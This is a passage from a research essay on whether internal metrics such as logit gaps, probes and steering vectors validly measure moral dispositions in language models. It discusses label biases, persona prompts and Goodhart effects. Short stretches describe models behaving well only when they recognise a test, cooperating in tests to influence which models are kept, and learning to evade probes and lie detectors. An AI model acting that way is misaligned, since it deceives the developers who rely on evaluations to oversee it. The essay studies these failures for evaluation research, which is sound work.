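| Strict reciprocator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Never |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half the time |
| Repeats its own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Half the time |
| Does the opposite of the opponent's last move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Always |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

If the four histories are equally common, the first four agents all cooperate half the time. Suppose a researcher converts each agent's last-layer gaps into probabilities and averages them. The reciprocator's gaps might be +10, −10, +10 and −10, and the coin-flipper's would all be 0, but both averages are 0.5 and match the measured behaviour exactly. The reciprocator never breaks the rule against betraying a cooperator, while the coin-flipper breaks it half the time.

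Comparing all four numbers quickly distinguishes a reciprocator from a coin-flipper. With five answers per history, a coin-flipper has a $2^{-20}$ chance, or about one in a million, of producing the reciprocator's exact pattern.

Real models trained the same way can end up with very different profiles. A moralgym model card describes two models trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same learning rate and the same combination of game points and a deontological penalty. In each training episode, the model made a single move after an invented history, in which the opponent had cooperated 75 per cent of the time. The test used equal numbers of cooperative and uncooperative histories. Gemma-2-2B's profile was (1, 0, 1, 0), and Mistral-7B's was (0.94, 1, 1, 1).

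Gemma followed the moral rule more closely than Mistral, although it cooperated in only about half of its answers and Mistral in 98 per cent. The rule concerns only the two histories in which the opponent cooperated. Gemma followed it every time, while Mistral broke it in 6 per cent of the rounds after mutual cooperation. Gemma's behaviour also fits the reward better. Defecting earns more points in a single move, so the best policy is to cooperate only when defection is penalised, provided the penalty outweighs the points gained by betraying a cooperator.

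Even (1, 0, 1, 0) does not establish that a model has learned to reciprocate, because a model that only copied the label of the opponent's last move would have the same profile. Using different labels for the two players' moves would distinguish the two explanations. If the agent chooses between "action1" and "action2" and the prompt calls the opponent's moves "left" and "right", the agent can still reciprocate but cannot do so by copying a label.

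### Labels and positions

A profile can also fail to show that a model prefers a label. Suppose "action1" means cooperate in half of the prompts and defect in the other half. A model that always writes "action1" will then cooperate half the time after every history, like the coin-flipper. Splitting the results by the label's meaning reveals the difference, because the model always cooperates when "action1" means cooperate and always defects when it means defect.

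The same split works for the logit gap. Let $m$ be the model's leaning towards cooperation and $b$ its preference for the label "action1". If the two simply add, the gap between cooperating and defecting is

$$\Delta_1 = m + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_2 = m - b$$

where "action1" means cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. If the gaps are +3 and −1, then $m$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so the label matters twice as much as the leaning. The last-layer gap agrees with the model's output in both versions. A researcher who used only the first version would report a strong cooperative leaning and find that the behaviour confirmed it.

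*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a bias of this kind in repeated matrix games with actions named A and B. The models gave too much probability to A, either because they preferred the letter or because it came first. When the researchers reversed the order, the models still favoured A. Adding a stated belief about the opponent's strategy to the prompt removed much of the bias, so its size in one prompt does not reliably predict its size in another.

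Many game studies do not rule out this explanation. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether messages between models affect their play. Its main experiment always used the labels A and B in that order. The payoffs show that A was the cooperative action in all four games, so a preference for the letter A or for the first option would have counted as cooperation every time. The paper lists this as an unresolved question.

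*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used a stronger design. Each trial drew one of six pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F, and the order of the options varied at random from round to round. This stops a fixed preference from consistently favouring cooperation, but the preference still pulls the average cooperation rate towards one half. Researchers therefore need to randomise the labels and also report results for each one.

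Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the action labels when they trained their selfish baseline. Testing the deontological agent with the same swap, without retraining it, would show whether it had learned to cooperate or to write "action1".

### Beyond the training game

A model that follows a rule under any labels can still follow it in only one game. Tennant and colleagues tested transfer to other matrix games, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that those games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised.

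*Pedagogical Games*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested a much larger change of setting. The researchers fine-tuned language models on games that contained only numbers and no moral language, then placed them in interactive environments with unrelated content. The largest reduction in harmful actions was 35 per cent, which was not typical.

The improvement occurred only when the complexity of the training environment suited the model's ability and the training used iterated public goods games. In a public goods game, several players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, which grows and is then divided equally among them. If four players share a fund that doubles, each point a player contributes returns half a point to that player and two points to the group. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, such as the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, did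 not carry over.

A model trained on a pairwise game and one trained on a public goods game would both show a last-layer gap that matched their moves, so we could not use that agreement to tell which would behave better elsewhere. One possible reason they behave differently there is that copying the opponent is enough to succeed in many pairwise games, whereas in a group there is no single move to copy, but this explanation needs to be tested separately.

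Transfer can also follow supervised training on text. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned copies of a Mistral-7B model that had been trained only to be helpful. The fine-tuning used answers that another model had revised to follow one of four written constitutions: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-based, or subordinate to human authority. Each copy was trained on 1,000 examples, half about ordinary helpfulness and half about safety. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts, and the researchers removed examples that also belonged to certain other categories.

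The narrow models performed significantly better than the original on a general safety benchmark, and on specific categories filtered out of the training data. This is evidence that they learned more than a rule about one topic. However, a model that had become more likely to refuse any request that looks dangerous would also improve on such a benchmark, whichever constitution it had learned from.

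### Moral training under persona prompts

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether moral training survives instructions that work against it. He trained three models on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat opponent, using either a moral reward for actions or a reward from another language model that judged the moral quality of the reasoning. He then gave them short stories with four possible actions each, along with a prompt to adopt one of five personas that set ethics aside, including an expert, a pragmatist and a fictional character.

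Each action had scores between 0 and 1 on dimensions such as harm, deception and selfishness, and a lower average meant a more ethical choice. In the first experiment, with 30 stories, the personas raised the average score by 0.162 in the untrained Gemma-2-27B and by 0.153 after selfish training, but by only about 0.03 after either kind of moral training. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar but less certain pattern, and the differences between the Llama-3.1-8B versions were too small to be clear.

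A second experiment used 205 stories, five random seeds, and controls with random rewards. The moral runs and one of the random-reward runs included persona prompts in a quarter of their training episodes.

| Gemma-2-27B | Cooperation in the training game | Score without a persona | Average rise with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Over 95% | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward, personas in training | 95.4% | 0.062 | 0.168 |
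| Random reward, no personas in training | 95.8% | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Moral reward for actions | 97.6% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral reward for reasoning | 98.3% | 0.045 | 0.030 |

All five versions cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds, so a logit gap computed on the training prompt would correctly indicate strong cooperation for each of them. But under persona prompts, the versions trained with moral rewards behaved far better than those trained with random rewards. The cooperation rate hardly reflected the property behind this difference, so agreement with that rate could not validate a measure of the property.

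The random-reward runs show that neither exposure to personas during training nor further reinforcement learning was enough to produce the improvement. Singh makes a firm causal claim only for the reasoning reward, because the random rewards had the same range as the judge's scores and, like them, came after every answer. The action reward was active in only 10 of 3,040 training answers because the model so rarely defected, so some other effect of a rare reward might explain its result. The model trained on the reasoning reward may have learned the judge's preferences rather than a moral principle, and Singh did not check the judge against human moral judgements.

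The agreement could also arise because moral training taught the models to ignore personas in general. Every persona in the test pushed towards unethical choices, so refusing the role and acting on a moral rule would look the same. Giving the models a harmless persona, such as a cheerful shopkeeper, would distinguish the two. A model with a moral disposition should play the shopkeeper and still choose ethically.

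The protection was also incomplete. When the persona was a famous fictional schemer, the scores were 0.197 with the action reward and 0.167 with the reasoning reward, compared with 0.280 before training. With an unnamed fictional character, both scores stayed below 0.05. One research group wrote the scores for the actions and did not measure how closely independent raters would agree, so comparisons between versions are more reliable than the values themselves.

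These results don't contradict *Pedagogical Games*, even though Singh trained on a pairwise game. The clearest effect of that training was resistance to hostile instructions. Without a persona, the average score improved by less than 0.02, from an already low level.

### Approval and yes-saying

When a metric subtracts a "No" score from a "Yes" score, a bias towards answering yes could also explain the agreement. A model that has become more inclined to answer yes will appear more approving of every act it judges. Reversing the question exposes this bias. If a model answers yes to both "Was this act justified?" and "Was this act wrong?", its answers show a preference for the word "yes" rather than a moral view.

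Singh's moral training may have made the model more likely to answer yes regardless of the question. On 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent after either kind of moral training. The model still gave readable answers, but more of its yes-or-no judgements were wrong. Some questions asked whether an act was wrong, and others asked whether something was reasonable. A tendency to say yes would make the model too harsh on the first kind and too lenient on the second, while a stricter moral standard would make it harsher on both. Sorting the errors by question type would help explain the drop.

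Del Pinal and colleagues' test of ethical personas partly guards against yes-saying. It measures whether a model would say statements that express various moral outlooks, and sometimes the expected answer is disagreement. A consequentialist, for instance, should reject the idea of always following moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. The model trained narrowly on consequentialist examples agreed significantly more with consequentialist than with deontological beliefs, and a general tendency to agree would not produce that difference alone.

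A subtler possibility is that the agreement comes from general approval that isn't tied to any particular moral theory. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It found that the moral signal the models use lies in a small set of directions that the systems share, which it calls an endorsement subspace. Each system has its own direction in this subspace, so researchers can tell the systems apart. But in interventions, one system's direction could substitute for another's, though not always equally well.

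A probe could therefore identify the deontological direction correctly even if intervening along it affected endorsement under several theories. This fits Konrad and colleagues' finding that their framing signal reached every evaluative word pair they tested. Pretrained models already had the shared subspace, and supervised fine-tuning reshaped it, so finding such a subspace after moral training is no evidence that the training created it.

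Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, designed a test for this problem. They built one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations under an instruction to apply that theory and under a neutral instruction. They added the vectors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had another language model score every answer for its use of both theories.

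The Kantian and utilitarian vectors serve as controls for each other. A random vector can show that steering has some effect, but only the competing vector can show that the effect is specific to the named theory. Prompting the models to use one theory separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, the two vectors' effects on each score differed by at most a few hundredths. In some cases, a model wrote the same answer word for word under both vectors.

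The geometry explains why. If $v_K$ and $v_U$ are the two vectors, each of length 1, we can write

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what separates them. The separate part accounted for only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length. With a value of 6.25 per cent, the cosine between the vectors is $1 - 2 \times 0.0625 = 0.875$. A researcher who used the Kantian vector as an internal metric would get a reading of 1 from an activation equal to $v_K$ and 0.875 from one equal to $v_U$. The metric would describe a thoroughly utilitarian model as strongly Kantian.

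The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical theory much more than the effect of adding a paragraph of filler. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, shared less and did move the models in opposite directions when applied at a higher strength. The test can therefore detect a specific effect when there is one.

Xu and Sun derived their vectors from instructions, and moral fine-tuning might produce a more specific direction. The scoring also has limits, since a second model agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores, although it led to the same conclusions. Even so, a metric of deontological leaning should distinguish a deontologically trained model from a utilitarian one as well as from the original. Models trained with Tennant and colleagues' rewards could be used to test this. Both kinds of agent cooperate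 often, so a cooperation gap could match the behaviour of each without showing which theory it had learned.

### The words in the prompt

The wording of a game can change behaviour even when nothing morally important changes, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Circle and Square version of the Prisoner's Dilemma showed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that describing the players' differences instead of their similarities made models cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

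Numbers can have a similar effect. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a post on LessWrong, describes 2,009 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, each matched to one of six two-player games. Models playing against copies of themselves reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, but only 44 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stating the payoffs as numbers made models less likely to reach the highest-total outcome and more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its move alone. A model's leaning measured with a table of payoffs may therefore not apply when the same conflict is told as a story.

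The vocabulary of a moral question can be as prominent inside the model as its moral content. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons stood out on 54 moral prompts, using a tool that describes in words what each neuron responds to. Thirty-one of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers varied either how the trolley was diverted or who the people were, and kept the numbers of lives the same.

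About 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, both in trolley problems and in other prompts. These neurons ranked higher in trolley problems, where the highest was typically third on the list, compared with ninth in other prompts. But some of the most active neurons and groups of neurons had descriptions that reflected the setting, such as the mechanism in the story. Dasdan and colleagues call this situational anchoring. They also note that a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition might be active in the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of the game's moral content.

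One study's "vocabulary-trap" hypothesis is that incidental words activate features associated with a subject, and that these features change the verdict or its reasons even when the moral situation is equivalent. The study doesn't test this, because the researchers did not intervene on the neurons and kept only one answer per prompt. Of the 31 trolley answers, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 gave no definite recommendation. Ethics could play a large part even if only a small share of neurons are described as ethics-related, since many neurons with other descriptions could carry out moral reasoning together.

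To test the hypothesis, a researcher would need to change the words and the moral facts separately. If the model chooses on moral grounds, its choice should stay the same when a betrayal is rewritten as a story about trade, sport or farming, but change when the betrayer and the victim swap roles and nearly all the words are kept. A metric that moves more after the first edit than after the second is tracking vocabulary, even if it predicts the model's answer correctly both times.

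### Traces of the training text

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its activations on every subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each narrowly fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as giving bad medical advice or treating false facts about baking as true. They were built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

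The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences often corresponded to words related to the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added a difference to the fine-tuned model's activations during unrelated conversations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice gave investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An automated investigator with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models.

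This creates a problem for any metric that compares a model before and after moral fine-tuning. Suppose the average gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises by 2.5, from −0.5 to +2.0. If the same metric rises by 2.0 on recipes and news reports, only 0.5 of the increase is specific to the game. A probe trained to tell the two models apart would be especially misleading, because it could succeed on any text by detecting the constant trace.

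The paper suggests that the traces are a form of overfitting to training examples that all share a subject. Removing the traces made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made it harder for the model to learn the intended behaviour. None of the 33 models was trained with rewards for moral choices, and reinforcement learning on short answers may leave weaker traces. But the data for moral fine-tuning on a single game is uniform in the same way, since every example contains a payoff table and two actions.

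The trace could also explain the agreement found in Del Pinal and colleagues' personas. The training examples followed a written constitution, and the test used statements of the same moral outlook. The agreement might therefore come from familiarity with the ideas and phrases of that outlook rather than from a readiness to act on it. Testing the personas' choices in situations described without the constitution's language would help to distinguish the two explanations.

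### Recognising a test

A model might also choose well because the prompt looks like a test. A table of payoffs followed by a request to pick one of two actions looks much more like a textbook exercise than a deployed agent's work. The last-layer gap would agree with the model's good choice, and its failure to choose well would appear only in other settings.

Tests of moral competence give models many clues of this kind. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Fixed sets of cases appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, and cases from real life in only 20 per cent. By their assessment, only one paper required models to find the morally relevant facts in a stream of unfiltered information. Nearly all the others supplied scenarios in which those facts already stood out.

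Another problem with fixed tests is that newer models may have seen them in training. The review also found that 75 per cent of the papers compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, while 41 per cent checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Agreement with a reference answer does little to rule out the rival explanations in this section, because a model can reach the expected verdict through familiar wording or a remembered case. Consistency across altered versions of a case is better evidence against a rival explanation if the alterations target that explanation.

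Researchers can steer a model's activations to try to stop it from recognising a test, a method that Xu and Sun attribute to Hua and colleagues (2026). If the model then behaves worse, that suggests recognising the test had improved its behaviour. But Xu and Sun point out that the steering vector may also change neighbouring properties, so it needs a competing vector as a control. A simpler experiment places the choice in an ordinary task, with no payoff table or mention of ethics. For example, an agent that handles deliveries could receive a message that gives it an easy chance to cheat a partner who has kept an agreement.

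### Is a reliable regularity enough?

One reply to these arguments is that their standard for "moral" is too strict. On this view, an agent that reliably keeps agreements and avoids harm is moral in the only sense that matters for its use, whatever happens inside it. Tennant and colleagues define their moral rewards in terms of actions and consequences, and their deontological rule requires no moral feeling or understanding.

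Snoswell and colleagues give this reply some support. They distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on that understanding, and argue that language models are much better at understanding. When they apply moral terms to a model's behaviour, they mean what the model ought to do, where a failure could justify blaming its user or developer. They make no claim about the model's guilt or moral status. A user harmed by a broken agreement has little reason to care whether the agent understood what a promise is.

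Economists take a related approach, inferring preferences from choices without assuming anything about the thoughts behind them. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes testing AI systems this way before deployment, by placing them in controlled games and varying the actions, beliefs, roles and payoffs. The tests would show which action a system chooses under given incentives and whether the choice "is stable across payoff-equivalent descriptions".

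The reply is right that a moral disposition need not involve conscious principles or human-like reasoning. But this doesn't rule out the rival explanations, because each predicts different behaviour from a moral disposition in some situations. A model that prefers "action1" will betray a cooperator when the labels change, and a model that behaves well only in tests will not keep agreements outside them. Neither model behaves consistently enough to have a moral disposition even on the behavioural view, so that view needs the same experiments.

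It also weakens the case for inferring a disposition from final-layer agreement. If reliable behaviour is all we mean by a moral disposition, the most direct evidence is behaviour across varied situations, and a last-layer gap on one prompt adds little. An internal metric would be most useful where nobody has yet observed the behaviour, for example to warn that a model will fail in a new setting. To do that, the metric must track whatever causes the good behaviour in the settings already tested. A model that copied its opponent's label and a model that responded to its opponent's cooperation would have the same profile and the same final gaps in the training game, but we could expect only the second to keep its side of a delivery agreement.

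## When does optimising a measure break its link to behaviour?

Even a metric that tracks the cause of a model's good behaviour may stop tracking it once a laboratory trains models on the metric or uses it to choose between them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimising a proxy for a goal causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the two.

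This definition excludes metrics that were never linked to behaviour. If a logit gap only ever measured a preference for writing "action1", it was a poor measure of moral leaning before anyone optimised it. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher has to measure the link both before and after optimisation. Suppose the correlation between the gap and a model's written choices is 0.7 before training on the gap and 0.1 afterwards. That is a Goodhart failure if the correlation stays near 0.7 in a comparable model trained without optimising the gap. If the correlation was already 0.1 before training, the metric was never valid.

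### From a moral rule to a number

Several proxies stand between a moral rule and an internal metric, and each can part from the one before it.

| Stage | Example | How it can part from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rule | Do not betray someone who has cooperated with you | |
| Reward | A penalty for defecting if the opponent's last move was to cooperate | It covers one game and looks back one round |
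| Tested action | The model writes "action1" on 200 test prompts | The test prompts may differ from real use |
| Internal metric | The logit gap between the digits 1 and 2 | The researcher may read it on another prompt or at an earlier layer |

Optimisation can act at any stage below the rule. Training optimises the reward. If a laboratory trains ten models and keeps the best-behaved one, it optimises the tested action, and if it adds the gap to the reward, it optimises the internal metric. Final-layer agreement compares only the tested action with the internal metric, so it cannot detect a failure between the rule and the reward.

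### Training moves the gap and the action together

Suppose the model chooses between two one-token actions at temperature 1 and receives a separate reward for each answer, $r_C$ for cooperating and $r_D$ for defecting. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\,r_C + (1-p)\,r_D, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Delta} = p(1-p)(r_C - r_D)$$

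Training therefore raises the gap when cooperating earns more reward and lowers it when defecting does. With a penalty of 3 for betraying a cooperator, the gradient is 0.75 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 2.2 and 0.02 at a gap of 5. It shrinks as the gap widens because the model already defects so rarely that defecting even less would barely reduce its expected penalty.

For any weight $\theta$ in the model, the chain rule gives

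$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)(r_C - r_D)\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}$$

The reward affects the weights only through the gap. Training therefore equally reinforces a change that makes the model more responsive to cooperation and one that increases its bias towards the digit 1, if both raise the gap by the same amount. PPO estimates the gradient from sampled answers, which provide no extra information about why the gap rose.

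The gap is also the quantity that the metric reads and that the behavioural test samples. The two will therefore agree under any reward, including a faulty one:

| Reward | $r_C - r_D$ | Direct effect on the gap | Last layer matches the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own points | −1 | Falls | Yes |
| Both players' points | +2 | Rises | Yes |
| Penalty for betraying a cooperator | $+\xi$ after cooperation, 0 after defection | Rises after cooperation | Yes |
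| The same penalty, attached to the wrong history by mistake | 0 after cooperation, $+\xi$ after defection | Rises after defection | Yes |

The mistaken penalty would train a model to cooperate with defectors, but would not directly encourage it to cooperate with cooperators. The model's last-layer gap would accurately reflect this behaviour. A researcher would find the mistake by counting betrayals, since that compares the model's actions with the rule itself.

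The zero in the third row does not explain why Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent also came to cooperate after defection. The most likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that raised the gap after cooperation also raised it for other prompts.

### Four ways to lose the link

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a metric can break its link to the goal, and these often occur together. The regressional variant requires only noise. If a metric $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus a random error, selecting for high $M$ also selects for high error.

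For example, a laboratory might fine-tune 50 copies of a model with different random seeds and keep the one with the largest average gap on 20 prompts. Each gap is exact, but the 20 prompts are only a sample of the situations the model will encounter. If the true leanings and the sampling errors both have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the selected model's average gap will be about 3.2 logits above the mean of the 50 models. Its true leaning will be only about 1.6 logits above the mean, because the other half of the apparent gain is sampling error.

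The problem can be worse if the measure's errors are sometimes very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results that depend on the tails of the error, meaning the difference between proxy and goal. As these tails become heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring cases falls towards zero, and further selection becomes useless. If the tails are heavier still, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm.

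In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal within the range where people checked it, but not when it is pushed far beyond that range. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language model training, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality at first, but superficial features later dominate the score.

In moral fine-tuning, a rising average gap might at first mean the model has started to respond to its opponent's cooperation. Once the model cooperates in nearly all rounds that follow the opponent's cooperation, a further rise might reflect only a stronger preference for "action1". In a different kind of extreme case, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's strongest steering produced a reading that favoured cooperation while the model wrote no usable answer.

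The causal variant arises when an intervention on the system changes how the metric and the goal are connected. Suppose a laboratory adds the logit lens reading at layer 12 to the reward. The model could learn to add 5 to the gap at layer 12 and subtract 5 at layer 20, which would raise the metric by 5 without changing the choice.

Training that raises the gap at the last layer must make a one-token cooperative answer more probable relative to the alternative, because no later layer can undo the change. The same does not hold for written answers. In the medical-advice experiment, the safety margin collapsed while most of the advice stayed safe.

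In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. A model might do this by cooperating in tests only to influence which models its developers keep.

### Better arguments without better judgement

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show how a desirable measure can improve while the judgement it is supposed to indicate does not. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue well about moral dilemmas, on the premise that good arguments lead to good judgements. They paired each of 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature with five ethical theories. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs to produce its own reward.

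The proxy was reasonable at the start. On a separate set of arguments with human ratings, the untrained model picked the argument people preferred in 78.5 per cent of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. This rose to 93.3 per cent where the human preference was strongest.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
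| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy on the morals of fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The verdicts became much less sensitive to order, but the other measures stayed about the same or got worse. Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 4.8 points). The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured, and the model used them far more often by the second pass through the dilemmas. The model's confident tone is plausibly a result of optimising how arguments sound.

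Order-consistency was also easy to raise by other means. Four arbitrary examples in the prompt cut the flips to 4.3 per cent without training, while the model sided with the narrator in 48.8 per cent of cases. An internal metric that kept its sign when the options swapped places would have looked stable for the same superficial reason.

This is a Goodhart failure in the strict sense only if better arguments went with better judgements in the untrained model and training broke that link. The before-and-after scores fit this explanation and the alternative, that argument quality never predicted moral judgement, equally well. Checking whether the untrained model's best arguments support more accurate judgements than its worst would help to decide between the two.

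The judge also changed, because it shared the weights of the model being trained. It became more sensitive to order, although the model's answers became less so. The share of pairs it left unresolved, either because its preference depended on the order or because it declared a tie, rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent. On pairs it could resolve both before and after training, its verdicts matched people's as often as before.

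### Choosing the best layer

Researchers can lose the link between a metric and behaviour without training on the metric, by trying many metrics and reporting the best. Suppose someone reads a gap or a probe at each of 26 layers, correlates each reading with a model's written choices on 20 prompts, and keeps the layer with the highest correlation. That correlation can be high by chance even if no layer has any true relation to the choices.

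When the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured on 20 prompts has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23. The largest of 26 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best correlation among 26 layers is about 0.45. For a single layer chosen in advance, a correlation of 0.44 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the best of 26 layers with no true correlation would typically appear significant.

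The expected best correlation is lower than this for real layers because they are not independent. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors at layers 12 and 13 are nearly the same, and their chance correlations vary together. The expected best would be about 0.27 if the 26 layers varied like 5 independent ones, and 0 if they were all identical, since picking the best layer would then make no difference.

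Choosing among token positions and readouts as well raises the figure again. Three positions and two kinds of readout increase the number of candidates from 26 to 156, and the expected best of 156 independent correlations is almost 0.6. Using more prompts lowers the figure, to about 0.14 with 200 prompts and 26 independent layers.

Choosing the layer with the highest validation score is an indirect case of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, because the score is only a proxy for the metric's true validity. Selecting for a high score also favours layers that scored well by chance, so the winning score tends to overstate validity. Testing the chosen layer on fresh prompts removes this bias. Checking that the metric agrees with behaviour at the final layer doesn't remove it, because that check doesn't test the earlier layers.

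### Training against a probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, directly tested what happens to an internal metric when researchers train a model on it. They studied toxic language, which is easier to judge from text than a moral disposition. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and no alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes to predict those labels from the model's average activations at layer 20, the layer that gave the best validation results.

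They trained models on the probes in two ways. In preference training, the original model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the probe marked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The model learned to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The comparison model learned from pairs chosen by the text classifier. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity score added to the loss as a penalty. The gradient passed through the frozen probe, so the penalty acted directly on the activations.

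The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic answer above a random non-toxic one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Held-out probes were trained on other data and not used to train the model. Retrained probes were trained on the model's activations after it was trained. Before any training, 22 to 23 per cent of answers were toxic.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
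|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

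The probes stayed accurate after preference training, and toxicity fell. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to discriminate between answers by their probe scores encourages it to keep the features that the probe detects. A simpler explanation may be that the probe sorted the answers before training began and the loss contained only the probabilities of texts, so nothing rewarded the model for changing its activations while still writing toxic answers. The result supports using a probe to choose training data, but it is a weak test of whether a metric stays accurate when it is optimised directly.

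The penalty did apply direct pressure. With it, the single probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it, and retraining raised the AUC to 0.973. With ten probes, the AUC was 0.958 before retraining and 0.957 after. Toxicity was therefore still easy to read from the activations, but in slightly different directions.

The AUC can stay high even when the metric's level changes a lot, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose toxic answers scored 0.9 before training and harmless ones 0.2, and the penalty lowers these to 0.4 and 0.05. The AUC is still 1, but a detector with its threshold at 0.5 now misses every toxic answer. Anyone who measured toxicity by the average score would report a large improvement, even if the model wrote as many toxic answers as before. Wehner and Fritz believe that their penalty similarly lowered the scores while mostly keeping their order,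 and that resetting the threshold restores much of the accuracy.

The penalty itself had little effect on behaviour. The fall from 38 to 35 per cent was a difference of three answers in a test of 100, less than half a standard error. In a separate trial of three ways to combine ten probes, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to as much as 1,000 did not consistently reduce toxicity.

The model trained without any probe has the lowest figures in the table. After preference training on the text classifier's choices, even new probes reached only 0.770. A metric can evidently degrade without being optimised, so a Goodhart diagnosis needs a comparison model. But the experiment used a single random seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy, so the ranking of the methods could change.

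Wehner and Fritz cite two studies that found more evasion. In Gupta and Jenner (2025), models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but probes built on attention or on the highest score in a text were harder to evade. In Cundy and Gleave (2025), training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

### When more reward makes things worse

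*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) predates these experiments and gives the most general account of how a proxy reward fails. It studies small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where the true reward can be calculated exactly. The paper describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Any reward is a linear function of those frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a region with flat sides and corners.

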